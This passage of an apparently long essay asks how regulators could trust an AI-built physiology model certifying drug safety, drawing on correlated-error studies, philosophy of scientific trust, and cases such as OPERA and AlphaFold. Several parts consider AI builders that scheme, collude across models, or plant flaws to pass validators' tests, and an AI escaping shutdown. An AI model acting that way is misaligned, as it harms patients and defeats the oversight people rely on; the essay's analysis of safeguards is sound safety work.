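|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten from five small open models | 63% | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five small open models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models came from different companies, but they made mistakes on the same questions 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Adding more models like them would not help much, because at a correlation of 0.56 even an unlimited number of judges would provide no more information than 1.8 independent ones. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) likewise shows that when errors are uniformly correlated, adding models may reduce the chance of a wrong answer only to a fixed limit. The mixed group was more diverse,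 but its majority was right slightly less often than the three leading models' majority because many of its members were weak.

Forecasting is closer to what a world model does. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between three older models on 568 questions about real events. This figure overstates the problem, because each model's error on a question is its forecast minus the same outcome. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) also finds high correlations. However, Grok 4, which ranked third on its own, was the hardest model to replace in a group because its forecasts differed most from the others'. A slightly weaker system that makes different mistakes might therefore be a better choice for building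 a second physiology model.

None of these studies had AI systems build models of the body, and builders with years to work and separate laboratory data might share fewer errors. The studies are still a good reason not to assume that builders make independent errors just because they come from different companies.

### When the models disagree

The simplest rule is to certify a molecule only if every model passes it. Nobody then has to judge which model is right, and a planted flaw works only if every model contains one that lets the same molecule through. Greenblatt remarked that people would have other good options if even a quarter of a group of models were not schemers, but he worried that all of them might scheme and work together. Correlations measured on ordinary questions can't show whether they would, because those correlations reflect unintended mistakes.

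The rule's drawback is that it rejects more of the safe molecules. If each of five models independently rejects 20% of them, only about a third will pass all five.

To recover some of the others, people have to find out which model is wrong. A laboratory can settle a dispute about drug levels in the blood. But if one model predicts serious harm in 1 in 5,000 courses of treatment and the other in 1 in 20,000, only a very large trial could settle the dispute directly, so toxicologists would have to compare the mechanisms behind the two numbers. They would still be judging AI outputs, though they may have to judge one disputed enzyme instead of two million lines. They would also have to check that "liver failure" refers to the same thing in both models, since one might be predicting damage and the other a diagnosis.

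### What agreement is worth

Suppose 1 in 100 proposed molecules is harmful, and each model passes every safe molecule and 10% of the harmful ones. A molecule that one model passes has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful. If a second, independent model also passes it, the chance falls to about 1 in 10,000. With the correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured, it falls only to about 1 in 1,600.

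To know which figure applies, people need cases where they already know the right answer. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared mistakes on a small set of trusted examples, which works when mistakes are common. But by the rule of three, showing by testing alone that two models both pass a harmful molecule less than once in a million would take tests on about 3 million harmful molecules with no joint failure. A second model therefore doesn't remove the need for testing unless people have other reasons to believe that the two fail independently.

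Those grounds would have to come from how the builders worked. If both learned from the same medical papers, both will probably leave out an enzyme that no paper mentions, however different their code. They would do better to use different sources, one working from laboratory measurements of human cells and the other from patients' records, much as scientists trust a result more when another laboratory confirms it by a different method. The two models might then disagree because of the missing enzyme, since the patients' livers would contain it even if the laboratory cells did not. If no patient in the records had taken a drug that the enzyme turns into a poison, both models could still miss the enzyme.

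## How science trusts theories that no individual can check

Scientists routinely believe results that none of them could check alone. No physicist has examined all the evidence for the Higgs boson, and very few mathematicians could follow the whole proof that classifies the finite simple groups, but their confidence in these results seems reasonable. If toxicologists could trust a physiology model on similar grounds, they would not have to follow its two million lines. Philosophers disagree about what those grounds are, and some of their answers suit an AI-built model much better than others.

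### Hardwig on epistemic dependence

Epistemic dependence means relying on other people's knowledge for beliefs whose evidence one cannot personally check. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that such beliefs can be rational, and that people who insisted on checking everything themselves would hold cruder and less reliable beliefs.

His main example is an experiment on charmed particles, a short-lived kind of subatomic particle, whose report listed 99 authors. The equipment and the data collection each took about 50 person-years. Five groups then went through 2.5 million photographs to find 47 charm events, and one group spent about 60 person-years on its share. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a particular number in the paper. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that the result might require.

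A drug regulator could be in a similar position. Suppose a chemist knows how fast an enzyme breaks down a molecule. A cardiologist trusts the chemist and works out that the molecule breaks down too fast to reach a level that disturbs the heart. The regulator trusts the cardiologist. She has evidence that the cardiologist is competent, but none about enzymes or hearts. Hardwig thought we must say either that people like her can know things "vicariously", or that only the community knows them.

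He also argued that a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. In the charm experiment, somebody had measured each event, though no one person had measured them all. If an AI system works out how the enzyme behaves and nobody repeats the work, the chain ends with the AI system. The regulator then needs another reason to think the system's claims are reliable.

Hardwig allowed laypeople to reject an expert's opinion if the expert is lying or has an interest in the outcome. He thought such suspicions matter less among colleagues, who can test each other's arguments and will catch anyone who argues in bad faith. But even the best toxicologists may be laypeople compared with a superhuman model-builder. They would have good reason to worry about the builder's motives, and the builder might have no human colleagues able to catch it arguing in bad faith.

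### Three accounts of scientific trust

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asked how a scientific community should divide its efforts. Suppose 20 chemists want to discover the structure of a molecule and can choose between two methods. If *n* of them use a method, its chance of success is *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)), where *p* is the chance it would have with unlimited workers, and *k* measures how much each extra worker helps. Let *p*₁ be 0.6 for the better method, *p*₂ be 0.3 for the worse one, and *k* be 0.1 for both, and assume that at most one method can succeed. If everyone picks the better method, the community has a 52% chance of finding the structure. With *N* chemists in total, the best number to put on the better method is:

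*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂)/2*k*

This comes to 13 or 14 of the 20, which raises the chance of success to 59%. The community therefore does better if some chemists use a method they all consider worse. Kitcher suggested that less noble motives might help. Stubbornness can help too. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move continents, but a few geologists kept working on continental drift, which turned out to be right.

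The exact numbers shouldn't be relied on much. Muldoon and Weisberg, in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, found that models of this kind can predict the opposite result under more realistic assumptions. Kitcher's basic point is still relevant to certification, because if every toxicologist switched to the physiology model with the best test scores, nobody would develop a rival that might reveal its mistakes.

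Helen Longino's account relies more on criticism. She argues that data support a theory only in combination with background assumptions, and that scientists often need people with different assumptions to point out their own. Her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002), lists four conditions for a scientific community. It must have places where members can criticise each other, its members must change their beliefs in response to good criticism, and its standards for judging claims must be public. Members should also start with roughly equal authority, which they can lose by refusing to engage with their critics. In *The Third Way* (2002), Kitcher found her positive account fruitful but her favoured version of pluralism unclear.

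Naomi Oreskes argued in 1994 that nobody can establish the truth of a model of nature, but she still defends trust in science. In *Why Should We Trust Science?*, she gives two reasons: scientists spend their working lives studying the world, and they vet each other's claims through social procedures such as peer review, conferences and tenure. She compares trusting a scientist to trusting a plumber, whose references people should check. She also recommends more scrutiny when a scientist's funder has an interest in the result, which would apply if a drug company paid for the physiology model. Harvard University's *Why Trust Science?*, which summarises her book, describes consensus as a crucial sign that scientists have settled a question.

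Longino's and Oreskes's accounts both depend on critics who understand a claim well enough to object to it. A consensus among toxicologists is good evidence for the model if many of them looked for faults in it and could have recognised one, but much weaker evidence if they all accepted it because it had a high score.

### Epistemic opacity

Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, argues that computers have created a new problem, which he calls epistemic opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to someone who doesn't know all the steps that matter for justifying its result, and *essentially* opaque if that person could not know them all, given human limits. He thinks most computer simulations are essentially opaque to us because they are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce.

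Humphreys accepts a parallel with large teams in which nobody understands everything, but says the opacity has a very different source. In the charm experiment, a doubtful colleague could remeasure any photograph, but even thousands of colleagues together couldn't repeat a large simulation by hand.

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) reply that people don't need to follow a computation to be justified in believing its result. They start from reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Alvin Goldman, who developed this view, used the example of an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, it will probably make another tomorrow, and customers don't have to know how it works.

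Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable: verification and validation, agreement between different models, the past success of the techniques used to build it, and expert knowledge. To illustrate agreement, they describe two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one representing individual people and the other representing regions connected by travel. Their predictions of when the epidemic would peak matched closely, but the regional simulation showed 5% to 10% more of the population infected. The researchers traced this difference to the regional simulation's simpler assumptions about who meets whom.

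This account also lets Hardwig's chain end with someone who has tested the model. The regulator can trust the tester, even if the tester has no evidence about enzymes. However, Durán and Formanek accept that the tests must be reliable too, and say they cannot answer where this further chain ends.

Their four sources are also weakest where toxicologists would most need them. A new model has no history of its own. Expert knowledge, which they already consider a rather weak source, is thin for unfamiliar biology. Agreement between models is useful evidence only to the extent that their builders worked independently, and validation would need a very large number of test cases to detect harms as rare as 1 in 10,000. Reliability also carries over only to similar cases. For example, an espresso machine's record of making coffee is little evidence of how well it would make soup.

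### Two detectors and the Higgs boson

In 1964 Peter Higgs and other physicists proposed a field that gives elementary particles their mass, and Higgs pointed out that it implied a new particle. On 4 July 2012, two groups at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, announced that they had found what looked like this particle. The groups, ATLAS and CMS, each had about 3,000 scientists and used separate detectors of different designs on the same collider. Both detectors showed extra collisions corresponding to a particle about 133 times as heavy as a proton. Without such a particle, chance would produce an excess as large as either group's only about once in 3 million attempts.

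Physicists can fool themselves by adjusting an analysis until it gives the result they hope for. CMS therefore fixed its rules for selecting collisions before anyone looked at the new data in the range where the Higgs might appear, and ATLAS took similar precautions. This practice, called blinding, doesn't require anyone to understand the whole experiment, and people could use it when testing a physiology model.

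Agreement between the detectors was useful evidence but could still mislead. In December 2015, both groups reported a small excess that suggested another particle, about six times as heavy as the Higgs. Theorists wrote hundreds of papers about it. By August 2016 the groups had collected several times as much data, and the excess had disappeared. It had appeared in both detectors by chance. Neither group had claimed a discovery, because neither excess met the field's usual standard. They could settle the matter by running the collider for longer.

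ATLAS and CMS also shared the collider, many theoretical calculations and some simulation software. A mistake in any of these could have misled both experiments. But specialists had built and tested each one, so anyone who doubted one could ask them.

### Neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

OPERA, a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, recorded neutrinos that CERN sent through about 730 km of rock. In September 2011 the OPERA group reported that the neutrinos arrived about 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) earlier than light would have. The group estimated that the difference from the speed of light was six standard deviations. By this measure, the result was at least as strong as the later evidence for the Higgs boson.

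The group had been careful. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011), a corrected version of the group's paper, reports that surveyors had measured the distance to within 20 centimetres and that a timing link between the two sites was accurate to about 2 nanoseconds. The analysts had also worked blind, using out-of-date timing corrections until they had settled on their method. Late in 2011, the group repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses of neutrinos, and the neutrinos still seemed to arrive early.

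The main cause was a badly connected fibre-optic cable that carried a GPS time signal to the detector's master clock. *Some Considerations on Neutrinos and on the Measurement of their Velocity* (2013) reports that the poor connection delayed the signal by 73 nanoseconds. The error began in August 2008 and remained stable until the end of 2011, even during an earthquake in 2009. A second fault, in the clock, partly offset the delay.

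Blinding couldn't reveal the loose cable, because it guards only against errors caused by the analysts' hopes. Repeating the measurement didn't help either, because the group timed the new neutrinos through the same cable. The estimate of six standard deviations allowed for errors in the equipment, but only those the group had thought of.

Physicists were suspicious because the result conflicted with other evidence. In 1987, neutrinos from an exploding star had reached Earth within hours of its light, after a journey of about 168,000 years. If they had been faster than light by the proportion OPERA measured, they would have arrived about four years early. The comparison wasn't decisive, since those neutrinos had much less energy, but it gave physicists a strong reason to look for a mistake.

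A neighbouring detector, LVD, helped show when the fault began. Some particles from cosmic rays travel almost horizontally and pass through both detectors, so the difference between the two recorded times should stay the same from year to year. *Uncertainties in Constraints from Pair Production on Superluminal Neutrinos* (2012) reports that this difference shifted by about 73 nanoseconds in the middle of 2008. Another detector in the same laboratory, ICARUS, timed seven neutrinos, with no sign that they were faster than light. OPERA's follow-up paper, *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2012), reports that in May 2012 the neutrinos arrived within 0.6 nanoseconds of the expected time, well inside the margin of error.

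Physicists therefore found and corrected the error within months of the announcement, an impressive success for public criticism. But the cable had been faulty for three years before the announcement. If it had made the neutrinos seem to travel at exactly the speed of light, physicists would have had much less reason to inspect it. Similarly, toxicologists would quickly investigate a physiology model that rated aspirin as deadly as cyanide, but they might not notice if it wrongly classified an unremarkable new molecule as safe.

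Testing a physiology model against more results from a faulty blood test would repeat the test's error, just as timing more neutrinos with the same faulty cable would have repeated the timing error. Samples of liver tissue could expose the error because they don't depend on the blood test, much as the particles that crossed both detectors provided a separate check on the timing.

### The classification of finite simple groups

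In mathematics, a group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. Simple groups are the building blocks of finite groups, much as prime numbers are of whole numbers. Under the classification theorem, every finite simple group either belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. About 100 mathematicians contributed to the proof, which fills more than 10,000 pages in several hundred papers.

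Daniel Gorenstein, who had coordinated much of the work, announced in the early 1980s that it was complete. But one large case, the quasithin groups, relied on an unfinished, unpublished manuscript of about 800 pages by Geoffrey Mason. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith published a proof of this case in 2004, in two volumes totaling more than 1,200 pages. So for about two decades, Hardwig's chain led to a part of the proof for which nobody had the full evidence, while other mathematicians used the theorem in their own work.

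The ordinary safeguards had failed because Mason never published the manuscript, so journal referees never approved it. People outside the field had little reason to suspect that a step was missing, and the specialists who later found the problem had to read the manuscript themselves. In 2008 Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon closed a smaller gap, a case that earlier authors had left out because of a calculation error.

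Neither gap led to a new group, so the theorem survived. Mathematicians also had indirect evidence for it, since years of searching had produced no further exceptions. But no observation was likely to expose the missing step the way the supernova cast doubt on OPERA's result. Finding it took people who could understand the argument, and their number is shrinking. Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Solomon began a more unified second proof, partly so that the knowledge would outlast the generation that had it. Volumes of that proof have appeared since 1994. Computer proof checking has so far covered only part of the classification.

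An AI-built model might never have had such a generation of experts. People could also keep repeating in later reports that part of the model was "reviewed" after everyone has forgotten that the reviewer never finished.

### How often published results fail to replicate

These famous cases attracted far more attention than most research. The philosopher David Hull argued that scientists have a strong incentive not to cheat because they depend on their reputations. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this incentive works only if others are likely to detect cheating, and that scientists seldom try to replicate each other's results. Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper linked the MMR vaccine to autism, and his claims were not thoroughly discredited until 12 years later.

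When scientists have repeated published studies systematically, many of the results have not held up. In 2015 a large group of psychologists reported repeating 100 studies. Of the original studies, 97% had found statistically significant results, but only 36% of the replications did. In economics, 11 of 18 laboratory experiments replicated in a 2016 study. In 2012, scientists who had worked at the drug company Amgen said they could confirm only 6 of 53 landmark cancer papers. A later project repeated 50 experiments from 23 cancer papers and found that the typical effect was 85% smaller than in the original.

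These rates don't measure how often science as a whole is wrong. A replication can fail because of its own mistakes or because its conditions differ from the original's, and Amgen's scientists published few details. Most importantly, a well-established theory usually depends on many kinds of evidence, which supports Oreskes's advice to trust a consensus more than a single paper.

But a physiology model with thousands of detailed claims would have to rely on a single paper for many of them. If it included 1,000 such claims and 10% were false, it would contain 100 errors even if the AI system had read every paper correctly. Contradicted results also persist in the literature, so the system could learn a false claim from papers published after the claim was refuted. A good builder might give less weight to claims that nobody has replicated, and testers could check whether it does.

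### AlphaFold

Biologists already use AlphaFold, a theory-like product of AI whose reasoning nobody has followed. Developed by Google DeepMind, it predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is. It doesn't state laws of protein folding that a biologist could check.

Biologists accepted AlphaFold largely because of CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994. The organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have recently worked out but not yet published. Teams predict the shapes, and assessors score the predictions without being told which team made them. The main score runs from 0 to 100, and experts informally consider about 90 to be comparable to an experimental result. In 2020 AlphaFold's median score was 92.4 overall and 87 for the hardest category of proteins.

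The result was so surprising that the assessors wanted to rule out cheating. One of them, Andrei Lupas, gave the teams a protein whose shape his laboratory had failed to work out in ten years, so nobody could have leaked the answer. His laboratory had X-ray measurements of the protein that it couldn't interpret. With AlphaFold's prediction, it interpreted them in about half an hour.

This is the best available example of the approach that Durán and Formanek defend. Humans who couldn't follow how the predictor worked designed a fair test, scored it and reached a justified conclusion. The critics' fourth premise, that humans cannot assess such a capable model, is therefore false for AlphaFold as a predictor of ordinary protein shapes. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for their work on AlphaFold.

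Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions with crystallography data and found that about 10% of even the most confident ones contained very substantial errors. They recommended treating the predictions as hypotheses. AlphaFold is therefore adequate for planning an experiment, but not for replacing one when the details matter, which is a much narrower conclusion than that it understands proteins.

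Newer systems, including AlphaFold 3, also predict how a protein binds to a small molecule such as a drug. In 2025 Peter Škrinjar and colleagues tested several of them on 2,600 protein-molecule structures that laboratories released after the cutoff for the systems' training data. Accuracy fell sharply as the structures became less similar to those in the training data, and the researchers concluded that the systems had largely memorised how molecules bind. A contest with mostly familiar kinds of binding would have made the systems look much more accurate.

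Another 2025 study, by Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill, tested whether the systems had learned the physics of binding. The researchers changed the amino acids in a protein's binding site, removing the features that held a molecule in place. In one test, they filled the site with bulky amino acids that left little room for the molecule. The systems often still put the molecule in the same place, sometimes with its atoms overlapping the protein's. A chemist could recognise this failure without an experiment, because such an overlap is physically impossible.

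The 2024 CASP contest included RNA, a molecule related to DNA that has far fewer known structures than proteins do. The assessors reported in 2025 that predictions were generally poor, especially when teams had no similar known structure to copy. The best teams all relied on human experts. So an impressive record with proteins did not carry over even to another kind of biological molecule.

These failures matter for the drug example, because a planner would propose new molecules that bind in new ways. The drug example also requires much higher reliability than biologists need. A contest with 100 proteins and no serious failures would show only that the failure rate is probably below 3%. Biologists can accept a higher rate than that, because they can check an important prediction in the laboratory before relying on it, and a wrong prediction usually wastes time rather than causing deaths.

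### Conditions for trusting a certifying model

The cases suggest six conditions that make it reasonable to trust results that no individual can check. Few scientific results have fully met all six, but an AI-built model would meet fewer of them at first.

| Condition | Does the physiology model meet it? | Could people arrange it? |
|---|---|---|
| Time for errors to surface | Not if builders keep replacing it | Yes, if patients wait longer for new drugs |
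| Many independent critics | Only partly | Largely, with a public model and paid critics |
| Reputations at stake | Yes for the company, no for the AI system | Yes, for people and companies |
| Repeated experiments | Yes for common effects, rarely for rare harms | Yes, but at great expense for rare harms |
| Survivable mistakes | Yes for society, no for some patients | Partly, by starting with few patients |
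| A subject that does not deceive | Yes for the body, perhaps not for the model | Only partly |

More computing power can speed up the review of a model, but it can't make a side effect that takes ten years to develop appear sooner. If builders replaced the whole model every year, critics might still be examining one version while regulators used the next. Regulators could accept certificates only from versions that had been public for several years. Builders could also change one part at a time, so that much of the earlier criticism would still apply.

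Longino's conditions suggest how to organise the critics. A company that keeps its model secret gives outsiders little to criticise. Even if it publishes the model, someone has to answer objections and correct errors. A hospital pharmacist who reports an unexpected reaction should get a proper response, even though the model has a better overall record than she does. Kitcher's argument also supports paying some groups to develop rival models, even less accurate ones. It may help if those groups don't talk to each other too much. Kevin Zollman found in a mathematical model that communities with fewer connections were less likely to agree early on a wrong theory, though other researchers found that this effect disappears under different settings.

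Scientists have a reputation to protect, and one who fakes data may lose a career, but an AI system doing research has no career to lose. Training that penalises the errors people find may leave the ones they miss. A company can lose money and customers, so governments could make it pay for harm caused by false certificates, though this would be less effective if the harm appeared after the responsible managers had left. Eric Winsberg, Bryce Huebner and Rebecca Kukla have raised a similar problem for large human collaborations, where it can be unclear who is able to answer for the result. Regulators could require a named person to answer for each part of the model, but that person would need to understand the part well enough to vouch for it.

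People also need to agree on which mistakes are worse. Torsten Wilholt argues that when scientists rely on each other's results, they trust their colleagues to strike the same balance between false alarms and missed dangers as they would. A drug company may want fewer false alarms than its patients would. Regulators can choose the balance openly by setting the error rates themselves, without understanding the model's internal workings.

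Hospitals can repeatedly check predictions about blood levels, and different laboratories can check them with different equipment, which is the main lesson of the OPERA case. Predictions about rare harms are harder to check. Scientists trust results about rare events partly because they can collect data for years, as they did at CERN, but a company can't do this for each of thousands of new drugs before selling it.

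OPERA's mistake embarrassed its members, and two of the group's leaders resigned, but nobody was hurt. Scientists can correct a mistake like that because they, their instruments and their critics are all still there. The same is true after a dangerous drug harms patients, and regulators can limit that harm by having the drug given to only a few hundred people at first. People might not be able to correct a certifying model's mistake if they had relied on the model to decide whether an AI system could safely control the computers and power supplies they would need to shut it down.

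Natural scientists can usually take the sixth condition for granted, so it is easy to overlook. Neutrinos don't change their behaviour to fool a detector, and a liver doesn't hide its enzymes. But people validating a physiology model are studying the model as well as the liver, and an untrustworthy builder might have designed the model to pass their tests.

Scientists can be bad at studying something that sets out to fool them. In 1979 two young magicians working with James Randi, a professional magician, went to a laboratory at Washington University in St. Louis and claimed to have psychic powers. Randi had sent the laboratory's director, a physicist, a list of precautions against trickery, but the researchers did not follow them strictly at first. The magicians bent spoons and tampered with sealed envelopes for about two years. When the laboratory took Randi's advice and tightened its controls,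 their apparent powers largely disappeared.

People can take similar precautions with an AI-built model by keeping test cases secret, collecting the data themselves and making sure the builder doesn't control the measuring equipment. Randi's advice worked because he already knew the tricks, but nobody has comparable experience of how a superhuman builder might mislead its reviewers.
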